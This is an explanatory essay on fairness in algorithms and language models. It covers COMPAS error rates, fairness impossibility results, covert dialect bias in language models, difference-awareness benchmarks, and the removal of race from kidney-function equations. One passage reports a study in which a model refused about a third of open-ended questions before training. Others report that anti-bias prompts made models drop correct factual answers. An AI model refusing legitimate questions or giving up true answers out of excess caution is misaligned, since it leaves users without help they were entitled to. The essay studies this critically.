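If one person reads a stereotyped story and forgets it, leaving nobody worse off, Lippert-Rasmussen's account gives little reason to object, while Hellman's still might. When a company repeats the pattern in millions of stories, both accounts give developers a reason to change the model, so they seldom need to choose between them. Hellman's account matters most as an answer to the excuse that a model only repeats what is true, since a true statement can also demean someone.

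### Why can't a test be fair by every measure?

When a program judges thousands of people, we can count its mistakes, but counting them doesn't avoid the argument about meaning. Measures of fairness can conflict, as they did over the mathematics applicants, and so can measures that only count mistakes.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. As Johnson reports, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate it did white defendants, and it wrongly labelled white defendants as low-risk more often. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same probability of reoffending for defendants of either race. Both claims can be true, as an example with round numbers shows.

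Suppose a test flags people as likely to reoffend. Its precision is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and its sensitivity is the share of reoffenders it flags. Both are 80% in each of two groups. The groups differ only in their base rates of reoffending, which are 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of reoffenders) | 40 | 16 |
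| Flagged in total (so that 80% are correct) | 50 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Nobody has to design the test this way, because the other numbers leave no alternative. If b is the base rate,

false positive rate = sensitivity × b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision

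When precision and sensitivity are both 80%, a group's false positive rate is 0.2 × b/(1 − b), where b is the group's base rate. The fraction b/(1 − b) is 1 for group A and 1/4 for group B, so their false positive rates must be 20% and 5%.

The developers could make both false positive rates 20% by letting the test wrongly flag 16 people in group B instead of four. But a flag in group B would then be correct only half the time, so a judge who treated all flags alike would be harsher on group B than the evidence supports.

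Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published general results of this kind in 2016. Kleinberg's version sets three conditions for probability scores. The first is calibration: in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30%, for example, should reoffend. The second is that people who will reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who will not reoffend should too. No method can meet all three conditions unless the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. The result applies to human judges as much as to programs.

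ProPublica's figures therefore do not prove that COMPAS relied on a false generalisation about Black defendants. Race was not among its inputs, although other inputs together correlated with race. Northpointe's reply does not prove that COMPAS was fair either, because the records used to check such programs contain arrests, not crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, a program can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overestimate how many Black defendants will commit crimes.

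### Are the measures requirements of fairness?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that most statistical criteria of fairness are not necessary for an algorithm to be fair. He imagines people who each have a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. A program predicts heads if the labelled chance is above 50%. It uses no other information, and no program could predict more accurately.

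The people are now divided between two rooms. In the first, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In the second, ten have coins with a 60% chance and ten have coins with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads as often as their labels suggest, each room will have ten heads and ten tails, so the base rates are equal.

In the first room, the program predicts heads 12 times and is right nine times, a precision of 75%. In the second, it predicts heads ten times and is right six times, a precision of 60%. Its sensitivity is 90% in the first room and 60% in the second, and its false positive rate is 30% in the first and 40% in the second. Yet it does not seem to have treated anyone unfairly, because it ignores the rooms and would make the same prediction for a person who carried their coin next door. Hedden concludes that fairness does not require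 any of these measures to be equal. His example rules out every criterion he considers except calibration.

The argument refutes the claim that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, but it is a weaker defence of any real program. The coins have perfect labels, whereas COMPAS estimates a defendant's risk from a questionnaire and a criminal record, which may be better evidence about one group than about another. Unequal error rates are therefore still a good reason to check a program for unfairness.

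Calibration is not enough to make a program fair either. The lender in the earlier example could score every borrower at the default rate of their group, 20% or 10%, and ignore their income, savings and debts. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated within each group, because 20% of those scored at 20% would default, and 10% of those scored at 10%. But it would be judging all its customers by an accurate generalisation about their race, when it could easily have found out more about them.

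### Should developers remove accurate associations from language models?

Deery and Bailey argue that developers face a dilemma when a model's accuracy leads it to produce objectionable output. They distinguish descriptive accuracy, which is matching how things are, from normative correctness, which is matching how things ought to be. A camera needs only descriptive accuracy. They imagine one called the iBlur, which blurs out anything morally objectionable and so would be useless for identifying a robber.

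Their main example is an embedding that completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker". The answer is objectionable, but it reflects how people write. If developers leave such associations in place, the model may repeat them to far more people than the original writers reached, and those people may then write text that trains later models. Removing them makes the model a less accurate record of how people use language and may hide an injustice that people need to know about. Fazelpour and Danks mention research that uses a model's bias as a signal of real-world bias that nobody had noticed.

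Removing bias is also difficult. Bolukbasi and colleagues, who reported the analogy in 2016, devised a way to reduce gender bias in an embedding, but Gonen and Goldberg found in 2019 that the method mostly hid the bias. Deery and Bailey therefore recommend leaving the model alone and controlling its outputs, with different rules for different uses. For example, if a speaker says that a wife should be as obedient as a slave, a transcription program should write exactly that, but a chatbot should never give that sentence as its own answer to a question about marriage.

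Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had already questioned whether the models are accurate, arguing that web text contains too little writing by marginalised people and too much by racists and misogynists. Deery and Bailey accept that there is no dilemma if a model is inaccurate, because developers then have no accuracy to protect. But they point out that even a model trained on everything ever written would probably connect nurses with women.

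Yun and colleagues object on different grounds, arguing that making a model match the present state of the world is itself a moral choice because it assumes that this state is worth reproducing. They judge that the risk of spreading harmful patterns outweighs the value of leaving them visible, though they note that nobody has yet compared the two empirically.

The dilemma also arises in fewer cases than it might seem, because a model that accurately reflects how people use language can still be wrong about a particular person. Deery and Bailey used Google Translate to translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish, which has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", and then back into English. The second sentence came back as "She is a nurse." The association between nurses and women matched ordinary usage, but John's brother is a man, so correcting the output would have made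 it both less biased and more accurate.

A conflict remains when one output has to both describe the world and influence it. In 2018 women were 5% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies, and Google changed its image search to show more women for "CEO". Deery and Bailey doubt that the search results were an accurate sample before the change, but suppose they had been. Showing one woman in 20 would inform someone who wants to know who runs large companies, but might discourage a girl thinking about her career. A page of search results has to show both people the same pictures, whereas a chatbot can give the 5% figure to anyone who asks and still write a story about a woman who runs a company.

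## Can language models tell when a group difference should matter?

A chatbot has to use a fact about a group when it answers the factual question about chief executives, and set that fact aside when it writes the story. Resnik (2025) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that language models have no reliable way to tell such cases apart. On this view, harmful bias results from how developers build the models, and post-training can't remove it.

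### Three true statements about nurses

Resnik uses the word "nurse" as an example. Nurses work in healthcare, they tend to wear blue at work, and a nurse at a formal event will probably wear a dress. All three statements are true in the United States today, but only the one about healthcare is part of what the word means.

A hospital visitor who needs a nurse can reasonably look for someone in blue. But many people would object to a party guest who guessed that the nurse in the room was one of the women in dresses and not one of the men in suits, even if statistics supported the guess.

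Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. The word "nurse" occurs more often near "hospital" than near "theater" because of what it means, and more often near "she" than near "he" because of how society distributes jobs. Both associations help the model predict the next word, so pretraining does not distinguish between them. Resnik sees an early version of this point in Caliskan and colleagues' remark that text contains neutral, problematic and veridical associations.

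Deleting the bad associations would be difficult, because a model can connect words that rarely appear together. *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae both tend to appear near the word "outnumbered", so a model can link them as stories of a few people facing many. A stereotype may likewise depend on long chains of indirect connections.

Resnik argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not solve the problem. The raters follow the developer's instructions and are far fewer than the people who wrote the training text, so their judgements replace one poorly understood set of biases with another. Norms also change. For example, Americans stigmatised glasses in the 1930s, which is hard to imagine now.

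Another reason is the training method. A model that only maximised its reward might learn to produce gibberish that scores well, so developers also penalise it for moving too far from the pretrained model. Resnik argues that developers therefore can't train hard against a stereotype without risking the useful structure around it.

The penalty makes change costly, but it does not rule it out. In the standard form of this training, the ideal result is

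new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model continues a sentence about a nurse with "she" nine times as often as with "he". If "he" earns a reward about 2.2β higher, the two become equally likely, because e^2.2 is about 9. The harder problem is deciding when to give that reward, since it would be a mistake in a sentence about a nurse called Mary.

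Resnik is right about what pretraining rewards, but a model may still learn something about the norm, because people also write about stereotypes they resent. For example, a surgeon might write in her memoir that she is tired of patients taking her for a nurse. A model that predicts such writing well has probably learned something about which assumptions cause offence. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction when asked, but says this description need not be connected to how the model behaves. Researchers can test whether the two are connected.

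### The formula for harmful bias

Resnik also offers a way to measure bias. Let P(o) be the probabilities a system gives to its possible outputs before it receives an input, and P(o | a) the probabilities after it receives input a. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they are the same. Resnik defines bias as

B = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o))

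On this definition, a judge who convicts 90% of defendants regardless of the evidence is infinitely biased. Resnik points out that the definition is neutral. Any system that relies partly on prior expectations has some bias.

For harmful bias, Resnik compares two versions of the input. One, r_f(a), contains all the information the system uses. The other, r_n(a), leaves out whatever it would be wrong to use, such as an applicant's sex:

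B_h = 1 / D(P(o | r_f(a)) ‖ P(o | r_n(a)))

The inverse has the wrong effect here. Suppose a recruitment program would have a 50% chance of inviting an applicant if it did not know her sex.

| Probability of an invitation when the program knows her sex | D | Harmful bias (1/D) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.131 | 7.6 |
| 45% | 0.005 | 200 |
| 50% | 0 | infinite |

The program that halves her chances gets the lowest score for harmful bias, and the one that ignores her sex gets the highest. Using D instead of its inverse would rank them correctly. The inverse appears in both the preprint and the published article. Resnik says that his definitions are not meant to be final, and his argument about nurses does not depend on them.

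Even the corrected formula would measure only a system's use of information it should ignore. A program that left out sex when explaining who is subject to the American military draft, which applies only to men, would have a harmful bias of zero but give the wrong answer. To use the formula, someone must also decide in advance which information is unacceptable for each task, and Resnik doubts that models can make that judgement.

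### Prejudice against a dialect

Resnik's main evidence that post-training leaves bias in place comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 12 language models, from versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4, prompts that never mentioned race but contained short texts in African American English or Standard American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart "I am so happy when I wake up". They measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as descriptions of the speaker.

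The models linked African American English most strongly to adjectives that were more negative than the ones Americans chose for African Americans in any comparable survey since 1933. When the prompts named the race openly, the models' associations were much more positive. Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes triggered by dialect covert and those triggered by naming the race overt.

The dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the African American English speakers and 22.8% of the Standard American English speakers. Tests with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors indicated that a general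 bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

To examine the effect of training with human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The average for the covert stereotypes did not change significantly, going from −1.15 to −1.03. Larger models had less overt prejudice than smaller ones but more covert prejudice.

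Comparing two commercial models can't isolate the effect of feedback, because the models also differ in other ways. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with three methods of learning from preferences and measured its associations before and after. The overt associations shifted, but the overall pattern of covert ones hardly changed. That pattern differed from the one Hofmann and colleagues found. Llama 3 linked African American English with both the worst and the best traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones.

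Later studies have found the covert bias in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models gave the tweets in African American English worse ratings on almost every trait, and the gap usually widened when they rated both tweets together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size grew by about 52%. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more bias than tests on single texts suggest.

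Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling the dialects increased the bias of two of the models in side-by-side comparisons, which they present as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' results. But they named a dialect in their labels, while Hofmann and colleagues named a race in their prompts. Both findings could be correct if developers have trained models to speak well of Black people but not of the dialect.

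The effects can be small. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more probable after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in Standard American English, and about 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin. These differences were only modestly larger than those found when comparing a person who likes red with a person who likes blue.

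All ten models linked African American English with more negative adjectives when judging a roommate. Some of the effect may come from unfamiliarity, because the models were much worse at predicting text in African American English and Pidgin. For Pidgin, they raised the probabilities of both "loud" and "quiet", which a stereotype would not explain.

These studies support Resnik's claim that the usual post-training can leave a harmful bias largely intact, but they do not prove that no training could remove it. Hofmann and colleagues observe that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The feedback may even favour the standard dialect, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English.

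Kondapally and colleagues tried training directly for equal treatment by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to give each tweet in African American English the rating it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap in ratings between the two versions narrowed for about half of the traits and widened for others. When it rated tweets side by side, the results were less consistent.

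A different hidden bias was easier to reduce. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. Across eight models, bias was on average twice as large when the questions were worded negatively. Instructing the models to consider the opposite wording and revise their answers reduced the measured bias by 93% on average.

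### Tests that a group-blind model can pass

In all these dialect tests, the right response is to ignore the dialect. A model could pass them by ignoring every difference between groups, but it would fail at other tasks. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis. Showing people of several races is sensible when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, but historical facts limit who can plausibly appear in a picture of Nazis.

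*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to confusing fair differentiation with prejudice. It also mentions that Claude said the military's fitness requirements were the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. We can't tell from the Nazi images alone whether Gemini lacked the relevant history or had learned it and applied a rule about diversity anyway. Only a lack of that history would mean that Gemini could not tell the cases apart.

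Wang and colleagues sort fairness benchmarks into three kinds. A descriptive benchmark has questions with factual answers, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. A normative benchmark has questions whose answers depend on values, such as who should get a loan. A correlation benchmark measures associations, for example by comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". It doesn't specify whether those associations should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. The argument over image searches for "CEO" arose from the same ambiguity.

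A model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on 32 of the 37 existing fairness benchmarks the researchers reviewed. One of these 32, DiscrimEval, treats a model as discriminating if its advice about going on a date depends on the other person's gender or age. Only three of the 37 both made their aim clear and required a model to recognise a group difference. More than half of the 37 were correlation benchmarks.

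Wang and colleagues therefore built eight benchmarks with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each, 16,000 in total.

| Benchmark | Kind | What a model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries had a larger share of a religious group |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is overrepresented in a job |
| Law | Descriptive | When American law permits or requires different treatment |
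| Asylum | Descriptive | Which religious group has a stronger claim of persecution |
| Stereotypes | Normative | Which assumption about a person is more harmful |
| Offensive phrases | Normative | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Which group needs more help to enter an occupation |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Who may take part in a cultural practice |

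In each benchmark, half of the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them alike. For example, a shop that bans headwear may forbid a job applicant to wear a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. In the cultural benchmark, the expected answer is that a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, while a Lakota person need not. But a festival choosing between two equally experienced speakers on podcasting should not prefer either.

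### Two scores

Every question offers two groups and a "no difference" option. Suppose a model gives the following answers, where group 1 is correct whenever the groups should differ.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions where the groups differ | A = 600 | B = 100 | C = 300 |
| 1,000 questions where they do not | D = 150 | E = 50 | F = 800 |

Difference awareness is the share of the first thousand questions that the model answers correctly:

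DiffAware = A/(A + B + C) = 600/1,000 = 0.60

Contextual awareness is lower if the model also picks a group when it should not:

CtxtAware = A/(A + D + E) = 600/800 = 0.75

A perfect model scores 1 on both, and random guessing scores about 1/3 on both. Neither score is enough alone. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever one exists, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. A model that correctly picks a group ten times and otherwise answers "no difference" scores 1 on CtxtAware but only 0.01 on DiffAware.

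Wang and colleagues compare CtxtAware to precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct. But their formula leaves out B, the cases where the model correctly identifies a difference but selects the wrong group. Including those answers would lower the score in the example from 0.75 to about 0.67 (600/900).

The researchers tested ten models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, GPT-4 and Claude families in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had almost perfect scores on existing fairness benchmarks, from 0.95 to 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones.

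More capable models, as measured by the general knowledge test MMLU, tended to score higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Greater capability seems to have made models better at avoiding false distinctions but no more likely to draw true ones. The comparison covered only ten models, all from one period, so it doesn't show whether later models continued the pattern.

Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered DiffAware scores. The researchers tried four such prompts on three of the larger models, including one stating that it was illegal to take any protected characteristic into account. Scores fell most on the normative benchmarks, but the prompts also made models change correct factual answers. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The asylum benchmark was the exception, perhaps because the prompts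 made models more likely to choose a group than to deny asylum to both.

Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences had the opposite problem, raising DiffAware but lowering CtxtAware. A general instruction can therefore make a model draw more or fewer distinctions, but it doesn't seem to help it draw the right ones.

### Do models use equal treatment as a shortcut?

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may score low on DiffAware because of heuristic substitution, psychologists' term for replacing a hard problem with an easier one. To answer one of these questions, a model has to work out whether a group difference is relevant and then what follows from it. The researchers suggest that models instead judge whether an answer treats everyone the same. They offer this as an alternative to the explanation that models can't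 recognise when a difference matters.

If that is right, separating the two steps should help. In the researchers' two-stage prompt, a model first decides whether group membership is relevant to the question, then answers based on that decision. They compared this with asking the question directly, asking the model to reconsider its answer, giving it definitions of the two principles, and showing it two solved examples from the same benchmark.

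The experiment used the four normative benchmarks and ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. The two-stage prompt had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 model-benchmark combinations. This suggests the models had some ability that the direct question did not bring out.

However, DiffAware leaves out the questions where groups should be treated alike. In the appendix's affirmative action results, the two-stage prompt raised Qwen2.5-14B's correct answers from 514 to 866 out of 1,000 on questions where it should choose a group, but lowered them from 778 to 134 on questions where the correct answer was "no difference", so its overall accuracy fell from about 65% to 50%.

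Compared with a direct question, the two-stage prompt improved overall accuracy in 18 of 20 cases on the benchmarks for stereotypes and offensive phrases, but in only 9 of 20 on those for affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can lead models to draw too many distinctions.

Some of the errors arose in the first stage. Llama-3-8B classified group membership as relevant to every question about stereotypes and affirmative action, although it was relevant to only half of them. Most of the other models' answers were also heavily skewed on at least some benchmarks. The models often treated groups as different by default.

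Replacing a model's first-stage decision with the correct one helped on the affirmative action and cultural appropriation benchmarks. On affirmative action, it raised Gemma-2 9B's overall accuracy from 52% to 90%. It made little difference on the other two, so recognising that a difference matters is evidently not enough if a model can't work out what to do about it. Qwen3-8B even had a higher DiffAware score on offensive phrases when the researchers supplied the wrong decision (11.2%) than the right one (4.9%).

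### What happens when researchers switch off neurons?

Zhang and colleagues also studied the artificial neurons in seven open models. They gave each model the same question with either the correct first-stage decision or the opposite one, and recorded which neurons responded most strongly to each. Then they switched off the top 100 of these neurons in every layer and tested the model on affirmative action again.

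| Neurons switched off | Average fall where groups differ | Average fall where they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to the correct decision | 14.2 points | 20.4 points |
| Chosen at random | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |

The neurons linked to "difference" and those linked to "equality" therefore help the model produce the corresponding answers. But the researchers identified these neurons by telling the model which principle applied. The results are good evidence that a model has internal mechanisms for applying a principle it is given, and weaker evidence that it can decide unaided which principle applies.

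The researchers also measured the activity of these neurons when models answered without help. In six of the seven models, the equality neurons were more active than the difference neurons in over 70% of cases. They interpret this as a default preference for equal treatment.

The models' answers do not always fit that interpretation. Qwen2.5-7B was one of the six, but when the researchers asked it the affirmative-action questions directly, it chose a group in about 847 of the 1,000 cases that called for equal treatment. GLM-5.1, which was too large for the neuron tests, fit the interpretation better. It gave the correct "no difference" answer about 98% of the time but chose the right group in only 11.8% of the cases where one needed more help. Defaulting to equal treatment may explain some models' mistakes, but others tend to choose a group even when equal treatment is correct.

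### Can training teach the distinction?

Prompts can only bring out what a model has already learned. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach small models to tell when a group difference should matter, using questions from Wang and colleagues' benchmarks. The models had to classify each question by whether a correct answer required recognising a real difference between groups, rather than answer the question itself.

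Before training, Llama-3-8B answered yes to 88.6% of the prompts, but yes was correct for 50.2%. It was correct on only 11.3% of the questions that called for equal treatment. Some of these errors may reflect an unclear task. One question was whether Togo or Hungary had a higher percentage of people without a religion. The model classified it as a neutral comparison that did not require awareness of group differences. The researchers marked this as wrong, though it is a reasonable reading.

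They then fine-tuned the model on explanations written by a teacher model that knew the correct labels. Over the whole procedure, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. Almost all of the gain came from the equal-treatment questions, where accuracy reached 72.6%. Accuracy on the other questions stayed at about 65%.

Those figures may overstate what the model learned. Wang and colleagues intended their questions for evaluation, not training, and many of them are rewordings of the same scenarios. The cultural benchmark's 2,000 questions, for instance, are based on only 67 scenarios of each type. If versions of one scenario appeared in both the training and the test data, the model could have relied on memory.

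Better evidence comes from a test on 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education. On these questions, the share of responses that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%.

The first stage of training also led the model to give some harmful explanations, a side effect that Pan and colleagues call "harm drift". In one example, the model was asked whether a Catholic diocese could favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. Before training, it wrongly said that only qualifications should count. Afterwards, it correctly said that the diocese could, but justified this by claiming that Catholics have a superior understanding of morality. Further training on safer explanations reduced the number of such cases by 72.6%.

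### Is Resnik right?

If Resnik's claim is that language models can't distinguish acceptable from unacceptable uses of group information at all, these results are strong evidence against it. A model trained on labelled examples learned to separate many such cases, including some in new open-ended questions. A model can therefore learn the distinction later, even though pretraining does not mark it.

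His weaker claim, that models do not make the distinction reliably, has much better support. After Pan and colleagues' training, more than a fifth of the responses to open-ended questions were still inappropriate. Several models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments swung, depending on the prompt, between ignoring differences and seeing them everywhere. The dialect studies show that a model can behave well when race is mentioned and badly when it is only implied, so good results on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

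Resnik's proposed remedy seems unlikely to be enough. He suggests building models that separate a word's stable meaning from what people currently associate with it, since the meaning of "nurse" doesn't include gender. But it doesn't include blue work clothes either, and he considers that association harmless. Even a model that perfectly separated meaning from association would need to learn which associations it may act on.

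### Who decided which answers were correct?

The answers to the descriptive benchmarks come from records and laws. A member of Wang and colleagues' team with legal training collected the legal scenarios by hand from American case law, and the scenarios reflect the law at the end of 2024. People can check these answers even if they dislike the laws, and a model can report what the law allows without endorsing it.

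The normative answers depend on values the researchers chose. In the stereotype benchmark, they treat an assumption as more harmful if it matches a stereotype, so assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist is worse than assuming that an atheist is. In the affirmative action benchmark, they assume that a group's underrepresentation in certain occupations justifies extra help.

Someone who opposes affirmative action on principle could know exactly how many Black Americans work in each occupation, still answer "no additional effort is needed" every time, and get a DiffAware score of zero. The score therefore measures agreement with a policy as well as the ability to recognise when a difference matters, and we cannot tell from a low score which is missing.

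Wang and colleagues advise people to choose the benchmarks that match their own values and generally not to average the results. They note that four of the eight benchmarks are specific to the United States and that the others probably reflect Western norms. They suggest John Rawls's "difference principle" as a guide to when groups should be treated differently. This principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged.

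Zhang and colleagues included the same principle in their two-stage prompt, so some of the improvement on affirmative action could come from telling the models which value to apply. The definitions alone raised DiffAware on that benchmark for seven of the ten models. The two-stage prompt raised it further for all ten, so the definitions can't explain the whole effect.

Future tests could separate a model's ability to apply a policy from its agreement with that policy by stating the policy in the question. For example, a model could be told that a training scheme offers places to any group whose share of an occupation is less than half its share of the workforce, given the relevant figures, and asked which groups qualify. Supporters and opponents of the scheme could agree on the answer.

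## When should a medical model use a patient's sex or race?

Medical questions are often easier to settle than questions about affirmative action, whose supporters and opponents may never agree on the correct answers. Researchers can compare a medical prediction with measurements of the patient's body or with later illness. Even so, American doctors have removed race from one of their most common calculations and kept sex, although the version with race was more accurate for most patients.

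### Why a kidney test depends on sex

The calculation estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Doctors can measure GFR directly by giving the patient a substance and tracking how quickly the kidneys clear it, but laboratories usually estimate it from the level of creatinine in the blood. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove, so a high level suggests that the kidneys are working badly. But it may also mean that the patient has a lot of muscle. Men have more muscle than women on average, so the same level suggests worse kidney function in a woman.

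*Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives the formula that the US National Kidney Foundation recommends. For creatinine levels above κ, it simplifies to

estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine/κ)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

where κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and women's results go up by a further 1.2%.

At age 60, with a creatinine level of 1.2 mg/dl, the estimated GFR is 69 for a man and 52 for a woman. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when GFR stays below 60, so the woman may need treatment and the man probably doesn't. A formula that ignored sex and gave them both the average, about 60.5, would miss her disease. Age also affects the estimate, which would be 83 for a man of 30 with the same creatinine level.

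Sex is only a rough guide to muscle mass, so the formula may underestimate the kidney function of a very muscular woman. This justifies testing her further rather than calculating every woman's result as if she were a man.

### The race multiplier

In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published an equation that also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. Earlier studies had found that, on average, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured GFR.

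For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 mg/dl, the 2009 equation gives an estimated GFR of 18 if he is not Black and 21 if he is. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis begin to accrue waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR is 20 or lower. The multiplier could therefore make a Black man start accruing time later than a white man of the same age and creatinine level. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the multiplier delayed both diagnosis and eligibility for transplants.

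CKD-EPI replaced the equation in 2021 with one that leaves out race. It gives this man an estimate of 19 whatever his race.

The delay would have been a mistake only if the multiplier made the estimate less accurate. In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared the equations' estimates with the measured GFR of 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error in each group, with a plus sign where the equation overestimated kidney function.

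| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021, fitted again without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |

For Black participants, the 2021 equation's typical error is about as large as the old one's, but in the opposite direction. Doctors are now less likely to overlook kidney disease in Black patients, but more likely to diagnose it in those who don't have it or to deny them drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys. For everyone else, the typical error grew from 0.5 to 3.9, so doctors are more likely to miss kidney disease in them.

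The gap between the groups more than doubled. When Inker and colleagues changed the proportion of Black participants in the data used to fit the new equation, the error moved from one group to the other but the gap stayed the same. If two groups have different average creatinine levels at the same GFR, adjusting a formula that ignores the difference can only change how the error is divided between them.

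These figures are weak evidence about transplants, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. The errors near the threshold of 20 could be quite different.

### Why did doctors accept the new equation?

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force in 2020. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it judged each option by six criteria, which included accuracy, the consequences for care, the diversity of the data behind the equation, and how easily laboratories could adopt it. The task force recommended that every American laboratory switch to the 2021 equation immediately.

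The loss of accuracy seemed tolerable. For every equation Inker and colleagues tested, at least 85% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value, which is good enough for many clinical decisions. They weighed this loss against the objection that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a choice between "Black" and "non-Black" ignores the variety within each group.

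Social categories can predict many things about people's health, so race could be useful for prediction even if it is social. The objection about variety is stronger. Inker and colleagues cite research by Flamant and colleagues that supports a smaller multiplier for African Europeans than for African Americans. A doctor in Paris who used the American multiplier of 1.159 would be extending an accurate statistic too far, which is the mistake Munton describes.

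A blood test for cystatin C does a better job than the race multiplier of making up for what creatinine alone cannot show. Cystatin C also indicates how well the kidneys filter, and its level can be converted into a GFR without knowing the patient's race. Equations that used both creatinine and cystatin C but not race were more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had a smaller gap between the groups. However, the test was not yet in wide use when the task force reported.

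According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation of laboratories, by contrast, still supports the 2009 equation but does not report separate values for Black patients. This version is more accurate for most Europeans, but it had the largest error for Black participants in Inker's data. The error may be smaller for Black Europeans if Flamant and colleagues are right.

### When leaving out race hides a risk

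Kidney function was one of many cases. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, count at least eight clinical algorithms that medical groups have revised since 2020 to remove race. In some cases, removing race could cause Black patients to lose care.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied the risk of developing colorectal cancer within ten years, using data on 77,836 adults, mostly from community health centres in the southeastern United States. Doctors often screen people earlier if a relative has had the disease. But Black participants were less likely to report a family history of it and more likely to say they didn't know, even though they had higher rates of the cancer.

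A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants but made no difference for Black participants. This is probably because "no family history" in a Black patient's record often means that nobody asked or the patient didn't know. A model that ignores race treats this missing information as evidence of lower risk.

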